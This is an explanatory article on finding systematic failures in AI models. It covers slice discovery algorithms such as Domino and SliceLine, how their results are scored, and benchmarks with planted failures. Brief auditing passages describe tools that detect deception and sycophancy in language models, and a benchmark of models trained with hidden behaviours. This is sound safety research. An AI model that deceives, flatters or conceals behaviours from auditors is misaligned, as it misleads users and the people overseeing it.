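# Finding systematic failures in AI models: slice discovery algorithms, model-assisted auditing and human exploration

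## What a slice is and the three ways of looking for one

Developers usually summarise an AI model's quality as an average, such as the share of test questions it answers correctly. Two models with the same average can fail in different ways. One may make scattered mistakes on unrelated inputs, while the other is reliable almost everywhere but makes most of its mistakes on one kind of input, such as questions that need three table lookups. Machine learning researchers call the search for such concentrated failures slice discovery, blindspot discovery or error analysis, among other names. For language models, it overlaps with auditing, in which researchers look for situations that bring out unwanted behaviour.

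Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly, or 90%. The test includes 100 questions of one kind, and the model gets only 50 of them right. It therefore gets 850 of the other 900 right, or 94.4%. These 100 questions are a tenth of the test but account for half of the errors, and a user who asks only such questions gets a wrong answer half the time. Smaller groups affect the average even less. Getting all 10 questions in a group wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

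Errors in real models can be even more concentrated than this. In *Not All Irregularity Is Equal*, Zhang (2026) trained two small neural networks to put Japanese verbs into the past tense, and both averaged about 97% accuracy over five training runs. One irregular verb type made up 0.9% of the data but accounted for 16 of one network's 53 errors and 22 of the other's 51. Zhang's disparity ratio is a group's share of the errors divided by its share of the data. It is 34 and 48 for these networks, compared with 5 in the example of the 1,000 questions.

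Later work on slice discovery often cites two early cases. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' gender classifiers on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries. The classifiers' overall error rates were between 6.3% and 12.1%, but they were between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the faces and at least 61% of each classifier's errors. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a chest drain in the picture and 0.77 for those without. A drain is the treatment,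 so the model did worse on untreated patients, who are in most danger. Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen their groups beforehand, whereas the X-ray dataset had no label for drains, and a radiologist noticed the pattern while reviewing the model's mistakes. Splitting the test data by recorded attributes remains the standard approach in medical imaging, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that these attributes do not always correspond to the failures that matter to patients.

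### Slices, failure categories and coherence

A slice is a subset of inputs that share a describable property, such as photographs of vintage cars, the example in Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*. Most slices are harmless. A slice is a failure category when the model does much worse on it than on other inputs, or shows an unwanted behaviour much more often.

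Researchers use different thresholds for "markedly" and compare the slice with different groups. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares accuracy on the slice with accuracy on the rest of the data and requires a gap of 10 points. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) compares the slice with all images of the same class, including those in the slice, and gives 20 points as an example threshold. For the 1,000 questions, the gap is 44 points when the slice is compared with the rest and 40 points when it is compared with the whole set.

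*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) instead used an absolute cut-off, flagging any labelled group of questions on which a language model gave at least one wrong answer for every two right ones. In a set of school mathematics problems sorted by curriculum standard, GPT-4o had one such group, containing 11.2% of its errors, and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo had five, containing 37.6%. Language models, like image classifiers, can therefore have concentrated failures. But on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, the cut-off flagged every mathematics subject for GPT-3.5-turbo. This showed only that the model is poor at mathematics, which was already clear from its average. The number of failure categories a model has therefore depends partly on where the researcher sets the cut-off.

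A useful group needs both a high failure rate and coherence, the degree to which its members fit one description a person can understand. If we draw 20 of the example's 100 wrong answers at random, accuracy on those 20 is zero, lower than on the genuine weak group, but only about half of them come from that group. No description fits them, and nobody could use them to predict which question the model will get wrong next. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses the same case to criticise evaluations that score a method only by the size or error rate of the groups it returns, since a random sample of mistakes would score very well. The group "questions that mention a river" is coherent, but if the model gets 90% of them right, there is nothing to report.

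Some researchers mean something stricter by coherence. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) defines it as predictions that are wrong for the same reasons. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, similarly want a failure mode to describe how the model fails, not only what the input is about. A model may fail ten questions about triangles for different reasons, such as misreading a diagram or making an arithmetic error, and the same mistake, such as forgetting a condition halfway through, may occur in every topic. Knowing a shared cause would be more useful to someone trying to repair the model, but a cause is harder to establish than a topic because it has to be inferred rather than read from the question.

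### Four steps, and who performs them

A search for failure categories has four steps: collect scored outputs, group them, describe each group in words, and test the description on fresh examples. These steps closely follow a framework by Cabrera and colleagues for how people make sense of a model. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) summarises the framework as collecting instances and outputs, forming schemas, forming hypotheses and assessing them.

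*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Asked whether London or Montreal is further north, GPT-5 wrongly answered Montreal. Asked whether a move from Ulaanbaatar to Paris means going north or south, it wrongly answered south. Both errors may be cases of the model taking colder places to be further north. That description is a hypothesis, a statement in words of where the model fails, and two examples are very thin support for it. A proper test would use new pairs of cities, some in which the colder city is further south and some in which it is further north. If the errors are concentrated in the first group, the hypothesis stands. If they are equally common in both groups, the model is simply bad at latitudes.

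People often act on the description without testing it. Johnson and colleagues imagine a company whose engineers conclude that their car's vision system misses stop signs in snow. The company might send cars out to gather snowy photographs or delay its launch in cold regions. If the hypothesis is false, the money is wasted and the retrained system may get worse elsewhere. The group that prompted a hypothesis cannot confirm it, because the search picked that group for its errors. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats groups of errors as a source of hypotheses and proposes checking each hypothesis against all the examples that match the description, on which the model may do well.

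Three approaches differ in who carries out the steps.

| Step | Slice discovery method | Model-assisted auditing | Human exploratory analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect scored outputs | A person supplies a labelled dataset | A language model often writes the tests, and a judge scores the outputs | A person chooses or writes inputs and reads the outputs |
| Group | An algorithm | A language model or an algorithm, sometimes along lines a person set beforehand | A person |
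| Describe | Usually a person, sometimes a model | Usually a language model | A person |
| Test on fresh examples | Usually a separate job for a person | A language model can run new tests | A person, if anyone |

A slice discovery method is an algorithm that takes a model's scored outputs and returns groups meant to be failure categories. Domino and PlaneSpot are two that recur in the literature. Nobody has to guess the categories in advance, but a person must still review the groups. The algorithm can also separate only inputs that are distinct in its numerical representation of them, a limit that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues noted in 2019.

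In human exploratory analysis, a person reads outputs, tries inputs and forms explanations, as the radiologist did with the chest drains. The person has to recognise the pattern and can easily miss rare categories. Eyuboglu and colleagues add that manual inspection is slow and prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an existing belief.

In model-assisted auditing, a language model does some of this work and may propose the tests, run them or interpret the results. Here the description often comes before the data. With Petri, an auditing tool from the AI company Anthropic, a researcher first describes in ordinary language a situation or behaviour to investigate, and the tool then produces the conversations. The researcher's expectations therefore shape the search from the start, whereas in a slice discovery method they enter mostly through the choice of dataset and, later,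 the interpretation of the groups.

### Discovery rate and false discovery rate

Suppose a model has 10 real failure categories, and a search reports 8 categories, of which 6 are real and distinct. The discovery rate, also called recall, is the share of the real categories that the search found, which is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The other 2 of the 8 reports, or 25%, are false. The false discovery rate is the expected value of that fraction, meaning its average over many repetitions of the search, and a single search gives one estimate of it.

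Reports that describe the same category count as one discovery. If two of the six real reports described the same category in different words, the search would have found five categories and its discovery rate would be 50%, with the false share still at 25%. Neither rate means much alone. A search could avoid false discoveries by reporting only one safe finding, but it would miss nine of the ten categories. It could also find all ten by reporting every group anyone could think of, but many of those reports would be false.

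When a method returns sets of images without descriptions, evaluators need rules for matching those sets to the true failure categories, which Plumb and colleagues call blindspots. They count a reported set as real if at least a chosen share of its images lie inside one true blindspot. They count a blindspot as found if the reported sets that belong to it together cover at least a chosen share of it, so "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can together count as finding "zebras". Their false discovery rate excludes every run in which the method found no true blindspot, which makes methods that sometimes return nothing real look better than they are.

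Both calculations assume a complete list of the true failures. Suppose researchers know of only 4 of the 10 categories, and the search found 3 of those 4 and 3 real failures not on their list. Scored against that list, the search appears to have a discovery rate of 75% instead of 60%. Five of its eight reports match nothing on the list, so its false discovery rate appears to be 62.5% when it is actually 25%. Real models have no complete list of failures, and nobody can make one by checking every describable subset of the data.

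Researchers can estimate how many reported categories are false without a full list of the real ones. They test each reported category on held-out data, examples kept out of the search, to see whether the model really does worse there. Johnson and colleagues checked hypotheses this way on new images. The test gives no information about categories the search missed.

### From errors to unwanted behaviour

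For an image classifier, or a language model answering exam questions, an error is an output that differs from the correct answer. Many of the behaviors people want to check in language models, such as flattery or evasive refusals, have no correct answer to compare against, so a judge, either a person or another model, decides whether an output counts as a failure. In Petri, an auditor model converses with the model under study and simulates the users and tools. A judge model scores each transcript on qualities such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and people read the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

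A failure category is then a type of situation where the judge flags the behaviour much more often than elsewhere. Some behaviours don't fit this definition neatly. If a model flatters everyone, there is no weak slice to find, and the auditor has to notice the flattery itself. A model that favours one country only in conversations about geopolitics is much closer to the original problem of finding a slice.

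The judge also introduces new mistakes. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had a judge model sort the failures of twelve language models on mathematics problems in eleven languages, and asked native speakers to assess 179 of the transcripts. The judge and the speakers agreed almost perfectly on whether the answer was right, with a kappa of 0.93 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would give). But kappa was 0.09 on whether the model had noticed a necessary detail and then dropped or misused it. Two native speakers agreed with each other on this category at 0.66, so it was not hopelessly vague. When Beesetty gave the judge the speakers' exact instructions, its agreement with the second group of speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64, so most of the disagreement came from the original prompt.

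The same study found another kind of false failure. The Bengali and Chinese translations of two problems lacked a clause that the reference answer depended on. Models solved the problems as written, but the judge recorded a reasoning error. Huang and colleagues warn that this can happen whenever a language model writes the tests, and they restrict their own tool to questions whose answers it can verify.

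### What each kind of study can measure

Researchers who want a complete list of failures have to create the failures themselves. They train a model to do badly on chosen slices, or to show a chosen behaviour, and then score a search against the failures they planted. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such test settings for slice discovery methods. Planting failures makes the discovery rate measurable, but the false discovery rate is harder to measure. A trained model may also have weaknesses that nobody planted, and a search that correctly reports one of those is scored as wrong. Plumb and colleagues dealt with this by generating simple synthetic images in which they controlled every feature.

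For language models, the main examples are audits of planted behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An investigator agent, a language model that questions another over many steps, then tries to identify the behaviour. It ends with ten guesses and succeeds if any one of them is right. The success rate measures discovery but not false alarms, because an agent with one right guess isn't penalised for nine wrong ones.

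Other studies start from existing labels. Stringham and colleagues took the groups of questions on which a model had been shown to do badly and checked which of them an automatic method could recover. This measures recall against a list that is probably incomplete. User studies examine how people describe a given group. Johnson and colleagues showed 15 people groups of misclassified images, collected 180 hypotheses and tested each one. This measured the share of hypotheses that were correct and revealed how differently people interpreted the same group.

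Finally, searches of real systems find failures that nobody planted. Researchers can run fresh tests to count how many failures are real and estimate what share of the reports was false. They cannot calculate a discovery rate, because nobody knows how many failures there were to find.

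## How algorithms find slices

A slice discovery method automates the grouping step of a search for failures, and the slices it can find depend on the information it uses to form groups. The oldest methods use the columns of a table, such as a person's age or occupation. Later ones group inputs that a neural network represents in similar ways, and some recent ones start from named concepts or from sentences that describe a possible failure.

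### Searching labelled properties

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presented Slice Finder, which searches tables for slices. It first divides numeric columns such as age into ranges, then treats each entry as a yes/no property, such as "sex = male" or "education = doctorate". A slice is the set of rows that share one or more of these properties, such as men with doctorates.

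Slice Finder's running example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. It measures the model's errors by log loss, which is zero for perfect predictions and grows as the model puts more confidence in wrong answers. The average loss is 0.35 overall, 0.41 for men, 0.22 for women and 0.45 for people in professional occupations. To calculate a slice's effect size, Slice Finder takes the difference in average loss between the slice and everyone outside it, and divides by the typical spread of individual losses. The effect size is 0.28 for men and 0.18 for professionals, although professionals have the higher loss. This is because men are compared with women, while professionals are compared with everyone else, whose average loss is about 0.33.

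A slice qualifies if its effect size passes a threshold the user chooses and the gap is statistically significant. Slice Finder checks single properties first and adds a second property only to slices that did not qualify. If "male" qualifies, Slice Finder never tests men with doctorates. This keeps the list short and the descriptions simple, but *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) argues that it can hide the most interesting slices, small ones with very high error inside a larger slice where the model is only somewhat weak.

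Their own method, SliceLine, gives every slice a single score:

score = α × (error rate in the slice ÷ overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (number of examples ÷ number in the slice − 1)

The first term raises the score of slices with a high error rate, and the second lowers the score of small slices. The user sets the weight α, which is above 0 and at most 1. The whole dataset always scores 0, and SliceLine returns the highest-scoring slices among those that score above 0.

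The model in the earlier example answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly but gets half of one group of 100 wrong. The group's error rate is five times the average, and the dataset is ten times the size of the group. With α at 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 9 = −2.5, so SliceLine would not report the group. With α at 0.95, the value in most of Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments, the score is 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 9 = 3.35, and the group qualifies. A group of 10 questions that the model gets entirely wrong would score slightly higher, at 3.6, but SliceLine would exclude it because a slice must contain at least 1% of the data or 32 examples, whichever is larger.

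The main difficulty is the number of combinations, since fifty yes/no properties can form about a quadrillion. SliceLine can skip most of them because adding a property only removes examples. If 20 questions mention a river, no combination that includes "mentions a river" can reach 32 questions. Adding a property also cannot increase the number of wrong answers, although it can raise the error rate, so there is an upper limit on the score. Suppose 200 questions mention a date and the model gets five of them wrong. Even a subset of 32 questions containing all five errors would score about −1 with α at 0.95, and larger subsets would also score below zero. SliceLine can therefore discard "mentions a date" and every combination that includes it without looking at the data again. It also discards combinations that cannot beat the best slices found so far.

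The Criteo dataset has 192 million rows and 75.6 million properties, but only 209 properties covered enough rows to matter. SliceLine had to evaluate 1,209 of the 21,736 possible pairs of these properties. It searched combinations of up to six properties in under 45 minutes on a computer cluster. Unlike Slice Finder, it is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices among the combinations it covers. On three other datasets, too many large combinations remained, so Sagadeeva and Boehm stopped at three or four properties.

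Both methods require that someone has already recorded the property that matters. If an X-ray table has no column for chest drains, neither method can find the slice "no chest drain". If a failure depends on how two columns relate, such as a loan larger than the applicant's income, neither method can express it directly until someone adds that comparison as a column. The same search works on a language model's exam results, but only after a person or another model has labelled the questions.

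### Grouping by similarity

Photographs and free text usually have no such columns, so methods for these inputs use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each input, so that similar inputs are near each other. The embeddings of two photographs of dogs on grass will usually be closer together than those of a photograph of a dog and one of a bridge.

Grouping similar inputs does not by itself find failures. When Chung and colleagues used ordinary clustering as a baseline on two tabular datasets, the clusters were large and had an average effect size of around zero, so the model did about as well inside them as outside. Later methods therefore use the model's errors when forming the groups.

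*The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest method, Spotlight, which uses the numbers in the last hidden layer of the model under study as the embedding. It moves and resizes a soft-edged ball in that space until the average loss inside is as high as possible. An example at the centre has weight 1, and the weight falls to 0 at the edge. The total weight must reach a minimum, which the paper sets at 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data, because otherwise the ball would shrink onto the single worst mistake. To find a second region, the algorithm reduces the losses of the examples it has already covered and starts again.

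On a model that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the first region consisted of reviews in Spanish. The model had seen only English in training and consistently rated them negative. Nobody had labelled the reviews by language, so a search over columns would have missed this. Sorting by loss alone would have produced a list of labelling errors, because the reviews with the highest individual losses were almost all mislabelled, such as one that called a CD a waste of money but carried four or five stars. The method found the Spanish reviews because it also required the examples to lie close together.

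### Domino step by step

Domino has three steps: embed, slice and describe. For ordinary photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues take the embeddings from CLIP, a separate network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, rather than from the model under study. Domino therefore needs only that model's predictions and can run on a model whose internals are hidden. CLIP's training places an image near the text that goes with it, so a photograph of a steering wheel and the words "steering wheel" get similar embeddings. CLIP is likely to represent specialised images such as X-rays poorly, so the researchers trained new embeddings on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports.

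The slicing step fits a mixture model, which assumes that every example came from one of several clusters and looks for the clusters that make the observed data most probable. Each cluster has a share of the data, a centre and spread in the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. For one example and one cluster, Domino computes:

P(cluster) × P(position given cluster) × P(true label given cluster)^γ × P(prediction given cluster)^γ

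For each example, it sums this product over all clusters and takes the logarithm. Adding these logarithms over all examples gives the log-likelihood, which the fitting procedure is meant to maximise. The procedure alternates between estimating which cluster each example belongs to and recalculating the clusters from those estimates.

The exponent γ (gamma) is the error weight. At γ = 0 the last two factors equal 1, and Domino groups by appearance alone. The higher γ is, the more the likelihood drops when a cluster mixes cars that the model recognised with cars that it missed. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 in their experiments. They advise users to lower it when the groups look incoherent and to raise it when the model does not do badly on them.

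Domino uses the label and the prediction as separate inputs, so it can tell missed cars from other objects mistaken for cars. Spotlight instead uses the loss, which may be the same for both kinds of error.

The mixture model also produces clusters on which the classifier does well, so Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those with the largest gap between the mix of true labels and the mix of predictions. The gap is large if, for example, 90% of the images in a cluster show cars but the classifier predicts a car in only 20%. But because the measure compares only totals, the gap is zero if half the images show cars and the classifier gets every image wrong. Domino makes such clusters less likely by starting each one from a single combination of label and prediction, such as "car, predicted not a car".

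To describe a slice, Domino averages its embeddings and looks for a phrase whose embedding points in the same direction. This alone would mostly return the name of the class, because the most obvious thing a group of missed cars has in common is that they are cars. Domino therefore first subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for "car" and one for "indoors". The slice averages (0.9, 0.5) and all cars average (0.9, 0.1). The word "car" is at (1, 0) and "interior" is at (0.3, 0.8). Domino scores a phrase by multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. Before the subtraction, "car" scores 0.90 and "interior" scores 0.67. After it, the slice average is (0, 0.4), so "car" scores 0 and "interior" scores 0.32.

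Domino can only choose phrases from a list prepared in advance. For one large photograph collection, the researchers made the list by putting each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia into the template "a photo of". Some phrase always ranks first, even if the images have nothing in common.

In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues run the method on a widely used image classifier, treated as a car detector. The classifier makes 155 errors on 50,000 images. The phrases for one group suggest cars photographed from the inside, and the images confirm it. Other groups show racecars, police vehicles and vintage trucks, and one has no visible theme. They use an error weight of 40 and 60 clusters, compared with a weight of 10 and 25 clusters in their main experiments. A user has to choose these settings without knowing the right answer.

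### A worked example of the error weight

To illustrate what γ does, suppose an embedding represents each of eight car photographs, A to H, as a single number, from 0 for street scenes to 9 for close-ups of the dashboard. Photographs E to H show car interiors.

| Photograph | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Model finds the car | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

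The task is to divide the photographs into two clusters. In this simplified version, each photograph belongs wholly to one cluster, and both clusters have the same weight and a fixed spread of 1. The true label is "car" for every photograph, so it doesn't affect the division. Maximising Domino's likelihood then amounts to minimising the sum of a distance part and a mixing part. The distance part is half the sum of squared distances from each photograph to the centre of its cluster. The mixing part is γ times the sum of the two clusters' penalties, where a cluster's penalty is zero if it contains only hits or only misses. For a cluster of n photographs of which a share p are misses, the penalty is −n × [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

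| Clusters | Distance part | Mixing penalty | Cost at γ = 1 | Cost at γ = 5 | Cost at γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD and EFGH | 5.0 | 4.5 | **9.5** | 27.5 | 50.0 |
| ABCDE and FGH | 11.6 | 2.5 | 14.1 | **24.1** | 36.6 |
| BCDE and AFGH | 32.0 | 0 | 32.0 | 32.0 | **32.0** |

No other division into two clusters scores better at any of these weights. At γ = 1, the algorithm separates exteriors from interiors, and the model misses three of the four interiors. At γ = 5, the algorithm drops E, the one interior that the model recognised. The remaining group has an error rate of 100%, which makes the model look worse on interiors than it is. At γ = 10, the algorithm adds A, a street scene whose only similarity to the dashboards is that the model missed it too.

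The low weight works well here because the failures happen to coincide with a visible gap between two kinds of photograph. If the model failed on only some of the interiors, a low weight could hide the failures in a larger group. The example also doesn't show that 10 is too high in practice, because real embeddings have a hundred or more numbers per image, so distances contribute far more to the total and the same γ has less effect.

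### PlaneSpot and Barlow

Plumb and colleagues designed PlaneSpot to reduce the number of dimensions much further, reasoning that clustering is usually easier with fewer. PlaneSpot takes the embeddings of one class's images from the model under study and uses scvis, a tool originally built to identify cell types, to turn each embedding into a point on a two-dimensional map. It then adds a third number, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight. This weight has a similar role to γ, but confidence is a sliding scale, so an image that the model barely classified correctly gets a similar value to one that it barely misclassified. PlaneSpot clusters these points with another mixture model and chooses the number of clusters using a standard criterion that penalises extra ones.

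PlaneSpot ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster of 100 images with 50 errors scores 0.5 × 50 = 25. A cluster of 10 images that are all wrong scores 10, and a cluster of 900 images with 50 errors scores less than 3. Like SliceLine's score, the product favours large groups with high error rates, but it has no adjustable weight to balance the two. Because PlaneSpot works on one class at a time, it would report a failure that affects both cats and dogs as two findings, if at all.

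Barlow, from *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), is closer to Slice Finder, except that a neural network supplies the properties. This network is separate from the model being studied and is trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because people can interpret the features of such networks more easily. Each feature is a number that responds to something visible, such as a buckle. Within one class, Barlow keeps the 20 features that are most informative about whether the model fails. It then builds a decision tree of at most three levels, which splits the images by whether a feature is above or below some value. It ranks the resulting groups by error rate times share of all errors, which gives the same order as PlaneSpot's product.

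In one example, the model misclassified 31% of images labelled "purse". Among those with a low value for one feature, the error rate was 42%, and these images accounted for 64% of the errors. The images that activated the feature most strongly, together with heatmaps, suggested that it represented buckles. None of the failures the researchers sampled from the low-value images had a visible buckle, so the model apparently relies on buckles to recognise purses. A person still had to work out what the feature meant, and a tree that uses a single feature can describe only failures associated with that feature's presence or absence.

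All four methods assume that the failures lie near each other in the embedding or share a feature in it. If a network gives nearly the same embeddings to X-rays with and without chest drains, no error weight will separate them into coherent groups. An embedding that groups questions by topic would split up the questions that need three table lookups, placing some under history and others under sport or finance. Using an outside embedding such as CLIP replaces one model's limits with another's. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that CLIP learned from web images and captions, whose social biases may affect which slices Domino finds and how it describes them.

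### Starting from concepts

Most of these methods form a group first and describe it afterwards, and the description may have little to do with why the model failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a classifier mistook a group of women for men, and Domino's explanation for the errors was the word "man". CB-SLICE instead forms groups from concepts that the model itself uses.

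This requires a concept bottleneck model. Such a model first estimates whether each of a list of named concepts is present, such as "asymmetry" in a picture of a skin lesion, and then predicts the class from those estimates alone. A researcher can overwrite one estimate, for instance by marking the lesion as asymmetric, and see how the prediction changes.

CB-SLICE uses such changes to find the concepts that most influence predictions for each class. For each misclassified image, it switches a concept on and off and measures how much the predicted class probabilities change, whether or not they move towards the right answer. It then clusters the misclassified images by the model's estimates for the most influential concepts. The fitting procedure favours clusters whose members share both the true concepts and the estimated ones, much as Domino's favours clusters with similar labels and predictions.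 Finally, CB-SLICE describes each cluster by the concepts that, if changed, would do most to move an image out of it.

Konforti and colleagues tested it on four image datasets with known weak groups. They matched each known group to the most similar reported one and calculated two figures, the share of the reported group's ten most typical images that belonged to the known group (precision at 10) and the share of all its images that did. These are the averages when the two parts of the concept bottleneck model were trained together:

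| Dataset and known weak groups | Top ten: CB-SLICE | Top ten: Domino | Whole group: CB-SLICE | Whole group: Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: birds on an unusual background | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| CelebA: blond men, women with heavy makeup | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| MetaShift: cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| MNIST-Sum: two rare combinations of digits and colour | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

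The comparison favours CB-SLICE in two ways. CB-SLICE clusters only the misclassified images, while Domino clusters all the images, and Konforti and colleagues think this probably explains part of the advantage. More importantly, the concept lists already contained the attributes that define the weak groups, such as the background behind the bird. The results therefore show that CB-SLICE can pick the right concepts from a list that includes them, but not what happens when the list lacks them.

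The descriptions can still separate two causes that an ordinary cluster would merge. In MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits. CB-SLICE found a group in which the model misclassified the right-hand 3 as a 2 and output 5 instead of 6, a weakness the researchers had not planted. In another group, the model correctly classified both digits as 1 but still output the wrong sum, because 90% of the training images with that pair were coloured red and the images in this group were not. The first failure calls for clearer examples of the digit 3, and the second for more uncoloured pairs of ones.

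CB-SLICE's main limitation is that it works only on concept bottleneck models. Someone must train one, or build one on top of an existing network, with accurate and complete concept labels. If a failure depends on something outside the labeled concepts, CB-SLICE can only describe it using the nearest ones available.

### Starting from worded hypotheses

*GH-ESD*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, removes the fixed list of tags. It is designed for object detection, in which a model must locate every object in a picture. Many failures there depend on a relation between objects, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person or a dumpster that looks like a truck. A sentence can describe both relations, whereas the tags "bicycle" and "hidden" do not record what hides the bicycle, and no combination of simple tags expresses a resemblance.

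The sentences come from two sources. A language model reads a short description of the task and proposes conditions likely to be difficult, such as "bicycle at night". Separately, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, writes captions for particular regions of the dataset's images. The language model then finds recurring attributes in the captions and turns them into further hypotheses.

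GH-ESD next checks each hypothesis against the images. It marks a region with a box and prompts the vision-language model to answer whether the hypothesis describes that region. The probability of "yes" relative to "no" gives a matching score between 0 and 1. If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more frequent as the score rises. GH-ESD takes the regions that score above 0.5, sorts them by score and measures the slope of errors against score within a sliding window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

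Dumpsters that resemble trucks passed this test. Very distant cars failed it because errors showed no consistent trend, and there were too few cars heavily hidden by trees to decide. One steep window is weak evidence of a general trend, because short stretches of data can slope upwards by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version based on rank correlation and statistical significance. It performed about as well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the original version.

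GH-ESD's developers built a dataset from over 12,000 images to evaluate the method. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 21 failure categories for detection. Annotators spent 1,500 hours marking examples of these and of 21 more categories for segmentation, the task of outlining objects. On detection, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, a method that searches combinations of tags. GH-ESD also reported far fewer slices, 102 against 3,666. By the developers' measure, 74% of GH-ESD's slices related to a real category and the slices covered 90% of the categories, compared with 36% and 71% for HiBug2. But the language model that judged whether slices related to categories, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses, so its judgments may have been biased towards its own kind of wording.

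Most of the success came from hypotheses the language model generated before it was given any images. These alone reached a precision of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for hypotheses drawn from captions and 0.73 for the two combined. The language model's general knowledge of what makes objects hard to see helps with ordinary difficulties such as darkness and obstruction. It helps less with weaknesses specific to one model or dataset, which the captions are meant to catch.

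GH-ESD's advantage mostly disappears on older image benchmarks. On Waterbirds, it and three other methods, including Domino, scored a perfect 1.00. Konforti and colleagues measured Domino at between 0.53 and 0.72 on the same dataset, using models they trained themselves and a rebuilt validation set. Published scores for one method can therefore differ more between studies than the scores of rival methods differ within a single study.

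Zhang and colleagues also used a discovered slice to improve a detector. They retrained it with extra weight on images that matched "bicycle partially occluded by a person", which raised its average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary retraining on all bicycle images raised it to 28.6.

GH-ESD can find a failure only if one of its two sources describes it, the vision-language model can recognise it in an image, and the dataset contains enough examples for a trend to appear. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a list of hypotheses may never be complete and suggest that people add to it.

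## Tests on models with planted slices

Researchers usually plant a failure by taking a dataset with detailed labels and altering it so that a model trained on it will do badly on one labelled group. They then run a slice discovery method without revealing the group, and compare the slices it returns with that group.

Eyuboglu and colleagues describe a model trained to detect neckties in photographs of celebrities. They selected 30,000 photographs so that neckties and eyeglasses usually appeared together (a correlation of 0.8), which let the model do well in training by treating glasses as a sign of a tie. The trained model correctly rejected 99.1% of all people without a necktie, but only about half of those who wore glasses. Domino returned ten groups for this model. One contained 69 photographs, almost all of people with glasses and no tie, and Domino's phrases for it described the planted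 group exactly.

### The Domino benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues repeated this procedure to build the benchmark they published with Domino in 2022. Of its 1,235 trained models, 984 classify photographs, 221 classify chest X-rays and 30 detect seizures in EEG recordings, which trace the brain's electrical activity. The researchers surveyed failures that others had reported in real systems and planted three common kinds:

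| Kind of slice | How the researchers planted it | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | The group makes up only 1% to 10% of its class | 202 |
| Correlated | The class usually occurs with another feature, and the slice is the examples that break the pattern | 706 |
| Mislabelled | Between 1% and 30% of the group's labels are wrong | 327 |

Domino found 36% of the planted slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. Rare slices were generally the hardest to find, and slices of every kind were harder to find when the planted effect was weak.

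Eyuboglu and colleagues scored the methods mainly by precision-at-10. They took the group that best matched the planted slice and measured what share of its ten most typical examples belonged to that slice. In the necktie example, the share was 100%.

The other nine groups that Domino returned for the necktie model had no effect on this score, which would still have been 100% if they had been random collections of photographs. The score also doesn't depend on whether the best group contains most of the planted slice or only ten examples of it. Precision-at-10 therefore measures whether a clear sample of the failure is somewhere in the output, but does not account for how many useless groups a person would have to look through to find it.

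Scoring a method by its best-matching group also raises its score by chance. If the planted slice makes up a fifth of the data and a method returns ten random groups, the top ten examples of each group would include two from the slice on average, but the best group would include about four.

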